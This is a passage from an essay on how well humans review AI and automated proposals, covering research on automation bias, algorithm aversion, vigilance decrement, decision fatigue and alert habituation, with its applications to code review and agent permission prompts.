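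*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this design. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

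| Type of event | Number | Mean correct, with the aid | Mean correct, without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

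The aid still improved performance overall, because students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better, but in Skitka's figures this is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. If the students had kept the same habits with a worse aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five.

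### When following the machine is reasonable

A reviewer who accepts a wrong proposal from a usually correct system is not necessarily biased. Suppose that an AI system answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, that the reviewer does so with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r].

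If the AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer is right 85% of the time, the AI is right in 77% of their disagreements, so a reviewer with no further evidence should defer to it. In the other 23%, a reviewer who defers will abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. The reviewer would make more mistakes by never deferring, but an auditor who looked only at the cases where the AI was wrong might call this automation bias.

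The calculation doesn't justify deferring in the flight task, where the students had reliable gauges in front of them. Deferring is reasonable when no better evidence is available or when preventing the errors isn't worth the effort of checking, but it is a mistake when a quick look would settle the question and an error would do serious harm.

Two experiments with pathologists show how much the effect of seeing an AI's prediction depends on the AI's accuracy. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 32 observations (0.6%), the pathologist was less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, and 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Improvements were more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged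 whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and could revise their estimate after seeing the AI's. They switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, which introduced a mistake 38 times and corrected one 29 times.

In the running example, only one submission in ten is good, so the system's record gives the reviewer no reason to defer to it. An agent's permission requests are different because nearly all of them are harmless. But a good record does not show which request is the rare harmful one, so the user still has to look at any command that could do serious damage.

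### Why people stop checking

People may follow wrong advice because they never look at the evidence against it, or because they see it but give it too little weight. Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together.

One is that people try to save effort. Approving a proposal often takes a click, while rejecting one may require a written reason, a corrected version or an argument with the submitter. In the earlier cost formula, A is the cost of a false approval, R is the cost of a false rejection and q is the probability that the proposal is good. If rejecting takes extra work with a cost of w, approving is cheaper for the reviewer when

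q > (A − w) / (A + R).

When both errors are equally bad and w is half as large as A, the reviewer approves any proposal with more than a 25% chance of being good, instead of more than 50%. In the running example, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would then approve about 20 good proposals and 16 bad ones a day, instead of 14 good and 5 bad. If w is larger than A, the reviewer approves everything.

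Diffused responsibility, the feeling that someone or something else is also answerable for the result, makes A smaller from the reviewer's point of view. The reviewer has to do the extra work of a rejection, while a bad approval usually harms other people. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

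Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, can affect even a hardworking reviewer. Someone who has read that a payroll program crashed because of an empty date field may check how the code handles dates and never consider another cause.

People can also learn to trust a system from a run of correct results. A user who has checked 50 harmless commands has some reason to think checking the next one will waste time. But people can also follow bad advice without overrating its source. Skitka's students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82% reliable when it gave an instruction, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

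Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained automation bias and complacency with a single model based on attention. Complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The joystick created that competition in the flight experiment. A programmer who answers permission prompts while writing other code is in a similar position.

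Eye tracking supports the idea that some people never look at the contrary evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists read scans with AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer (an omission error), the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. A better argument for the right diagnosis would not have helped a reader who had barely looked.

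### An experiment on checking AI-extracted data

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. This task is close to everyday AI review. Beck and colleagues' 2025 preprint contains the detailed figures.

Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain. The participant marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of task, and had expert answers for comparison. They randomly varied three things:

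- whether a participant who flagged a value also had to enter the right one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Participants who had to supply a correction flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones, as the effort explanation predicts. The abstract presents this as one of the two main findings. But these participants also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task.

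This is what one would expect if the extra work made people more willing to approve proposals without changing their ability to recognise errors. Whether that does harm depends on how many proposals are wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is. Accuracy held up in an experiment where four in seven values were wrong and false approvals counted the same as false rejections. The same shift could be harmful when people review an agent's commands, because a false approval there is much worse than a false rejection.

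Neither early mistakes by the AI nor the bonus had a clear effect on later answers. Participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or they may have judged each value without regard to the earlier ones. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so the result is weak evidence about how a salary or a promotion might affect reviewers.

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey on AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The finding still matters for a company that staffs its review team with its keenest AI users.

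The kind of error mattered far more than any of the manipulated conditions.

| Error in the suggested value | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits, as in a typing mistake | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table. To find the third, they had to apply rules that the researchers had explained in a tutorial and repeated on the screen. Checking one correct value also required specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The rejections seem to have come more from lack of understanding than from trust in the AI, since participants who trusted the AI would have accepted the value.

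Participants spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds). Their average score of about 67% was modest, since flagging all seven values without reading any would have scored 57%. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not tell how many errors participants missed because of the AI and how many because the task was hard.

### Doctors and recruiters given wrong advice

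In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
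|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at three levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct, so an employer who tested them with a reliable system would hardly notice the value of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the scans incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

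The experiment cannot show how much of the fall the suggestions caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate, and correct suggestions probably raised the scores on the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the percentages to clinics, because the AI was simulated and tested at only one error rate, 12 wrong suggestions in 40. Radiologists who used such a poor system for months might learn to distrust it.

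Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

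Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases would be about 28 points lower with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

That comparison probably overstates how far the errors misled people. The control group had correct advice on all six cases, so doctors in the other group received bad advice and also missed out on useful help. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The trial still shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from errors in a tool they were free to ignore.

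In recruitment, it can be impossible to tell from a single decision that a reviewer has followed a biased AI recommendation. In an experiment the University of Washington described in 2025, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two of another race, and the fifth was a weak candidate included to disguise the purpose of the study. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI recommendations moderately favoured one race, participants favoured it too. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

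Participants could make these choices without ignoring evidence, because either of two equally qualified people was a defensible pick. Automation bias in the narrow sense therefore does not describe the result well. The unfairness appeared only when the choices were added up. Wilson cited a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, but that review does little to protect applicants if the reviewer adopts the tool's preferences.

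Evidence from ordinary clinical work is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors' notes changed when a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. A program used to distinguish these notes from other doctors' notes did little better than chance, so there was no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the researchers did not plant errors, and a doctor who agrees with a correct assessment may write the same note with or without it. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how those doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

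### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's. In the best-known study, cited in Beck and colleagues' preprint, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. In AI review, this aversion leads reviewers to reject correct proposals.

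Both tendencies can occur in the same group of people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the answers and citations of an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 (36%). The doctors were about equally likely to make either mistake when they had the chance, but wrongly rejecting CORA's advice was more common overall because CORA was usually right when only one of them was. The doctors might have resisted a colleague's advice just as often, so keeping their own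 answers does not necessarily show an aversion to machines.

Earlier research that Beck and colleagues review suggests that people rely on a system more when it has shown that it can outperform them, and when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Dratsch and colleagues showed participants the system's strengths first by starting with ten correct suggestions. The research also suggests that visible mistakes encourage aversion, which longer experience with a system can reduce. The difficulty of the task and the person's knowledge of AI also matter. These patterns are not fully reliable, as the three early errors in *Bias in the Loop* made no clear difference.

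If algorithm aversion and automation bias apply to AI review, people who review speculative bug reports should lean towards aversion, because they see the system fail all day. Users who approve an agent's commands should lean towards automation bias, because they rarely see a harmful one. The prevalence effect pushes each group in the same direction as its bias, so the causes cannot be separated from a log of verdicts alone. To test for aversion, an organisation could take a random half of the queue and hide whether a person or an AI system wrote each proposal. This test could show how many pull requests GitHub maintainers reject only because they look AI-generated.

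### Explanations and citations

An explanation can make a wrong proposal more convincing, even though it should help a reviewer see why the proposal is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors saw CORA's answers with citations and judged whether each cited source supported the answer. For 192 questions, three doctors rated the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them found at least one supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. A citation that doctors judged supportive was therefore evidence that the answer was right. But these percentages imply that about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a citation that most doctors accepted as support.

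| | Doctor saw support in a citation | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors who saw support in the sources were more willing to change their minds, whether or not CORA was right. The researchers did not assign support at random, so a doctor already inclined to agree may have read the sources more generously. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions. Still, the doctors made mistakes after opening the evidence, unlike the radiologists who barely looked at a cancer.

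An explanation is most useful when it makes an independent check cheaper, as the working demonstrations in curl's bug reports do.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to a judgement first cannot anchor on the AI's answer, and any later change of mind is easy to record. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study worked this way, and after seeing CORA's answer they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They gave in to wrong advice 35% of the time, compared with 65% in the flight task, but the tasks, people and machines differed too much to attribute the gap to judging first. The tumour-cell experts also made an initial estimate, and their changes of mind did more harm than good.

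A better comparison would randomise the order. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors received the AI's opinion first and others used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors can evidently benefit from AI without answering first, but one group could still have deferred to wrong answers more often, despite the average gain.

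It is hard to judge many proposals, such as code changes, before seeing them. A reviewer could instead read the crash report and write down a likely cause before opening the agent's explanation, or read the changed lines before the summary. Two minutes of independent thought on each of the day's 300 proposals would take ten hours, so the reviewer would have to reserve it for proposals where an error would do serious harm.

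### Pauses, prompts and training

A forcing function stops people from continuing until they do something, such as wait or answer a question. None of these experiments made reviewers of AI proposals wait, so the evidence on pauses is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgements for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, although their estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. In visual search, making people answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets. A pause gives a reviewer time to check, but many reviewers will just wait for the button to become active. Asking the reviewer to type the name of the folder that a command will delete should work better, because the reviewer has to read the command to answer.

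Skitka tested several simpler measures with 144 students in the same flight task. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, the researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and the rest that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make specific errors as a result.

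Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a difference. Students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training and 3.3 for those told that they must check. No kind of training reduced omission errors. Article 14 of the AI Act, which emphasizes awareness of automation bias, may therefore help somewhat, but the students who had learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

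The result for pairs does not rule out all forms of second review. The two students shared a display, and one of them was also doing multiplication problems. Each could assume that the other was watching. Blind second review makes that assumption less likely.

In the hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect unconscious preferences. This reduction is small, given that participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

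Telling reviewers which proposals to doubt may be more effective than telling them to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

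The trial tested the two additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. Besides serving as a reminder, the traffic light gives doctors a second opinion from other AI systems. It should work well on planted errors that other models detect easily, but less well on natural mistakes that all the models share. In those cases, a green light could make a doctor even more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

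### Making rejection as easy as approval

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI's output is right and another correct whatever the first group flags. Rejecting an output then creates no extra work for the reviewer. A software team could similarly let the reviewer reject a change with one click and ask the agent, or another programmer, to fix it.

The change would lower w in the formula to nearly zero, which would raise the threshold for approval. The results of *Bias in the Loop* imply that this would reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. That is usually a good tradeoff for permission requests. In a queue of speculative bug reports, however, making rejection easy could lead reviewers to reject reports without reading them, as happened with insurance claims at Cigna.

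A team can also raise the effort of approving to match that of rejecting, for example by requiring a sentence of evidence for either verdict. The sentence gives an auditor something to check and makes it harder to approve a proposal without reading it. But if it takes 20 seconds to write, a reviewer with 72 seconds per proposal loses more than a quarter of the time for checking.

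## Whether judgement worsens over a long session

Effort, trust and anchoring can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong proposal even at the start of the day. Many people expect the same reviewer to do worse by late afternoon. In the running example, a reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each proposal finishes the tenth after 12 minutes and the 300th after six hours.

People use the word "fatigue" for three different effects. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch. Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions worsens later ones or pushes people towards the easiest option. Habituation is a weakening response to repetition, which Yu and colleagues suspected was happening on GitHub.

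| Effect | What drives it | Prediction for the 300th proposal, compared with the 10th | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | time spent watching for something rare | the reviewer is more likely to miss the rare kind | rest, or a more engaging task |
| Decision fatigue | the number and difficulty of earlier decisions | the reviewer is more likely to give whichever verdict takes less effort | a break from deciding |
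| Habituation | how often the reviewer has seen similar prompts, including on earlier days | a new user pays less attention to it, while an experienced user may ignore both | a prompt that looks different, or a long time without prompts |

These effects are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same mistake. In a queue of speculative bug reports, good reports are rare and rejecting is usually easiest, so a reviewer whose attention has drifted and one who is tired of deciding will both reject good reports. Harmful permission requests are rare and approving is easiest, so all three effects should lead reviewers to approve more of the harmful ones.

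Experiments could distinguish between these causes. If habituation is the cause, a prompt with a new layout should immediately get more attention, even at the end of the day. If decision fatigue is the cause, reviewers should stop drifting towards one verdict when both take equal effort. If a vigilance decrement is the cause, people should do worse after an hour of watching an agent work, even if they have made almost no decisions.

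Some kinds of decline are much easier to see in a log of verdicts than others. Suppose the reviewer of the 300 proposals starts the day with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, which gives a hit rate of 84% and an approval rate of 23%. By evening the hit rate has fallen to 69%. If this is because the reviewer has become stricter, with a threshold of 1.5, the approval rate falls to 13%, and a manager would probably notice. If instead d′ has fallen to 1.5 and the threshold has not moved, the reviewer misses just as many good proposals, but the approval rate is still 21%, so the log looks almost normal.

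### Watching for rare signals

Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of vigilance during the Second World War, after observing that radar operators detected fewer signals as their watches went on, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In the laboratory, he replaced the radar screen with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Detection of the double jumps fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* cites a 75-year retrospective that describes this decline as one of the most robust findings in attention research.

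*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* notes that later experiments usually last between 40 minutes and several hours. Researchers have also found the decrement in real occupations, including air traffic control, camera surveillance and airport baggage screening. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports that it occurs even when people can check and correct their answers. A correction key removed much of the prevalence effect in Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, but hasty key presses evidently do not explain the vigilance decrement.

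Psychologists disagree about why performance declines. Overload theories hold that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Underload theories hold that watching is so dull that people carry on mechanically while their thoughts wander. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that researchers can test these theories by varying how much people have to do at once. Overload theories predict a steeper decline when the task is more demanding, and experiments have found one, particularly in people who are short of sleep. Underload theories predict a steeper decline when the task is too easy. In their favour, people who report more mindlessness do worse when targets are rare.

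Other evidence is just as divided. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports that accuracy falls more over time when people have to hold locations in memory, which favours the overload theory. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* describes a link between unrelated thoughts and lapses of attention, which favours the underload theory. But it also reports that participants in these tasks rate their mental workload as high. Both theories could be right, but about different tasks. The dispute matters because a simpler screen would help an overloaded reviewer but might make a bored one perform worse.

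A reviewer who reads a code change for six minutes, runs a test and writes a verdict has a different task from Mackworth's volunteers, whose signal vanished within moments. The proposal stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Permission prompts are somewhat closer to the laboratory task, because dangerous ones are rare and each prompt takes only a moment to answer. The closest match is supervising a running agent by watching its actions scroll past and intervening if something looks wrong.

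If AI review followed Mackworth's timing, the decline would come in the first 30 minutes, which is only 25 proposals at 72 seconds each. A team that compared the morning's results with the afternoon's could therefore miss most of it.

### The parole rulings

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most concerned requests for parole, and the rest changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

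At the start of a session, judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. That share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Every judge ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, time served and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They also controlled for the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges had a daily quota in mind.

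Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tired by repeated decisions fall back on the easiest option, leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). The number of cases already heard predicted rulings better than the minutes elapsed, which suggests that making decisions, rather than time at work, was the cause. But the two measures rose together so closely that the data cannot separate their effects well. Streaks in the judges' rulings could not easily explain the pattern, since a streak shifts only the next verdict or two, not a whole session.

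Critics first objected that the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether it remained as large.

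Glöckner's own objection begins with the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a Cohen's d of 1.96, meaning a gap of 1.96 standard deviations between the two groups. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Few influences on human decisions are nearly that strong, which suggests that something other than tiredness caused at least part of the decline.

Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires, decides every case on its merits and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish before the break, the judge takes the break early and hears that case first afterwards. Favourable rulings take longer, so most of the cases that still fit near the end of a session end in refusal. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the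 cases short enough to start would end favourably. The postponed cases raise the favourable share at the start of the next session. The simulated curve of favourable rulings looked much like the real one.

The simulated judge has to guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, but Glöckner thinks a file's thickness or a lawyer's presence might have been enough of a clue. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the drop shrank to roughly 15%, and what remained depended partly on the original researchers' choice to leave out the last 5% of cases in each session.

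The same artefact could appear in a log of AI review. Suppose a bug report takes six minutes to reject and 30 minutes to approve, because approval includes the follow-up work. A reviewer with 20 minutes left will tend to leave a promising report until the morning and reject a few obviously weak ones instead. Approvals will then cluster at the start of the day even if the reviewer's judgement never changes. To avoid this, a team would have to compare proposals by order of arrival or assign them at random.

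### New parole data

Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and this time kept the cases at the end of each session. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from 60% to around 30%, still a big decline but much smaller than in the original study.

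Meier and colleagues also answered both sets of critics. The decline did not seem to depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and 11 other recorded characteristics were balanced across positions in the session. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline was mainly due to how judges planned their sessions.

The two papers describe the order of cases differently. In 2011 the researchers wrote that the order nearly always depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set the order at random. Only about 40% of the prisoners in its data had a lawyer. Either arrangement might be close to random, but outsiders cannot easily check, because the researchers had to promise the courts not to share the data.

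The new paper offers a rare clue about whether the later rulings were worse. Meier and colleagues used a prisoner's position in the session as a natural experiment and looked at who had returned to prison by 2013. They estimated that each additional percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of return by about 0.6 percentage points. If that estimate is right, many of the extra refusals late in a session increased reoffending. The estimate relies on the order being arbitrary and on position affecting prisoners only through the ruling. A judge may also have reasons to refuse parole besides the risk of reoffending.

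The parole studies support a modest conclusion for AI review, that experienced people in one demanding job probably became more likely to choose the easier verdict within an hour or so of a break. The famous fall in favourable rulings to nearly zero exaggerates the effect.

### The trouble with ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses a limited resource that runs down with exertion. In a typical experiment, some participants first do a task that requires self-control while others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task, on which the first group should do worse if the theory is right.

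Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, say their earlier meta-analysis of published experiments found a Cohen's d of 0.62, which looked like strong evidence. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when another team corrected for this bias, the effect was close to zero.

Large replications then found little or no effect. Glöckner reports that 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people in 2016 and found an effect of 0.04 (Cohen's d). Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a non-significant effect of 0.06. When they included people they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Another replication, in 12 laboratories, found a significant effect of 0.10. If the effect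 exists, it seems to be small.

Defenders of the theory blame the tasks. In the 2016 replication, participants read words on a screen and pressed a button for those containing an "e", and the supposedly tiring version only added a more complicated rule. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the original task had first made people form a habit and then override it. In some laboratories in the 2021 project, participants' second task was to guess answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that guessing well does not require self-control, so the task could not have revealed a loss of it. They also note that participants who reported more fatigue after the first task did worse on the second.

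These objections are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful for predicting what will happen to a reviewer. If specialists cannot agree on which tasks use up self-control, a manager cannot know whether reading bug reports does.

The failed replications remove the main theoretical reason for expecting a large effect after a few decisions, but they do not rule out a decline over a working day. The letter-crossing task in the 2021 project lasted at most 15 minutes, far less than six hours of review. People might also take more shortcuts late in the day because concentrating has become unpleasant, even if they have not used up any mental resource.

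### Drift in clinics

Many apparent examples of decision fatigue come from medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes a study by Linder and colleagues in which primary care doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. Writing a prescription is often quicker than explaining why a patient does not need one. Other researchers have found more opioid prescriptions and less handwashing late in the day. Maier, Lawrie and colleagues (2025), in *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care*, write that large observational studies have repeatedly found decision fatigue.

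One of the larger effects comes from an orthopaedic clinic, where surgeons scheduled an operation for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last, according to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Andersson and colleagues, one of whom led the clinic study, now doubt much of this literature. A clinic's schedule can put different kinds of patients at different times of day, and researchers have often decided which change counts as fatigue only after seeing the data. For example, they can interpret either a rise in prescriptions or a fall in operations as doctors choosing the easier option.

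To avoid these problems, Andersson and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data. They studied nurses who answer Sweden's medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. They predicted that nurses who grew tired of deciding would rely more on their usual rating for each type of complaint and would give higher ratings overall, because a high rating is the safe choice for a nurse too tired to ask more questions.

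In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with a little over half an hour and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. A separate analysis compared runs of at least five calls, with little rest between them, before and after a break.

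| Comparison | Choosing the usual rating (odds ratio; 1 means no difference) | Urgency rating (Cohen's d; 0 means no difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Near the end of a shift, compared with the start | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| Before a break, compared with after | 0.91 | −0.04 |

All four differences were small, and the two around breaks were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In each test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. The main comparisons used 9,648 calls for the shifts and 3,794 for the breaks, far fewer than the paper's headline total of 231,076. These samples were large enough to detect an effect half the size of the one in the orthopaedic clinic, but a weaker effect could have gone unnoticed.

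In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is more likely because different people call at night, when local clinics have closed, than because of decision fatigue. A researcher who used the time of day as a measure of tiredness could have reported the rise as fatigue.

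An important limitation for review is that their study measured how often nurses chose each rating, not whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse could make more mistakes in both directions and still rate the same share of calls as urgent, just as a reviewer's approval rate can hold steady while d′ falls. The nurses also had software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, and they took fewer than half as many calls as the 60 careful checks in the running example.

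The Swedish and Israeli results may differ because the work differs. A nurse talks to a new person every few minutes and has no strong reason to prefer one rating, whereas a judge can finish sooner by refusing. If so, AI review is more like the parole board when one verdict takes much less work than the other. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simulation in which the reviewer gets worse with every proposal assumes a decline that the field studies have not established.

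### Habituation and drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with prompts that people learn to dismiss. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug or an unusual dose. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Alert fatigue is a form of habituation in which a doctor stops responding to a kind of alert after seeing it many times.

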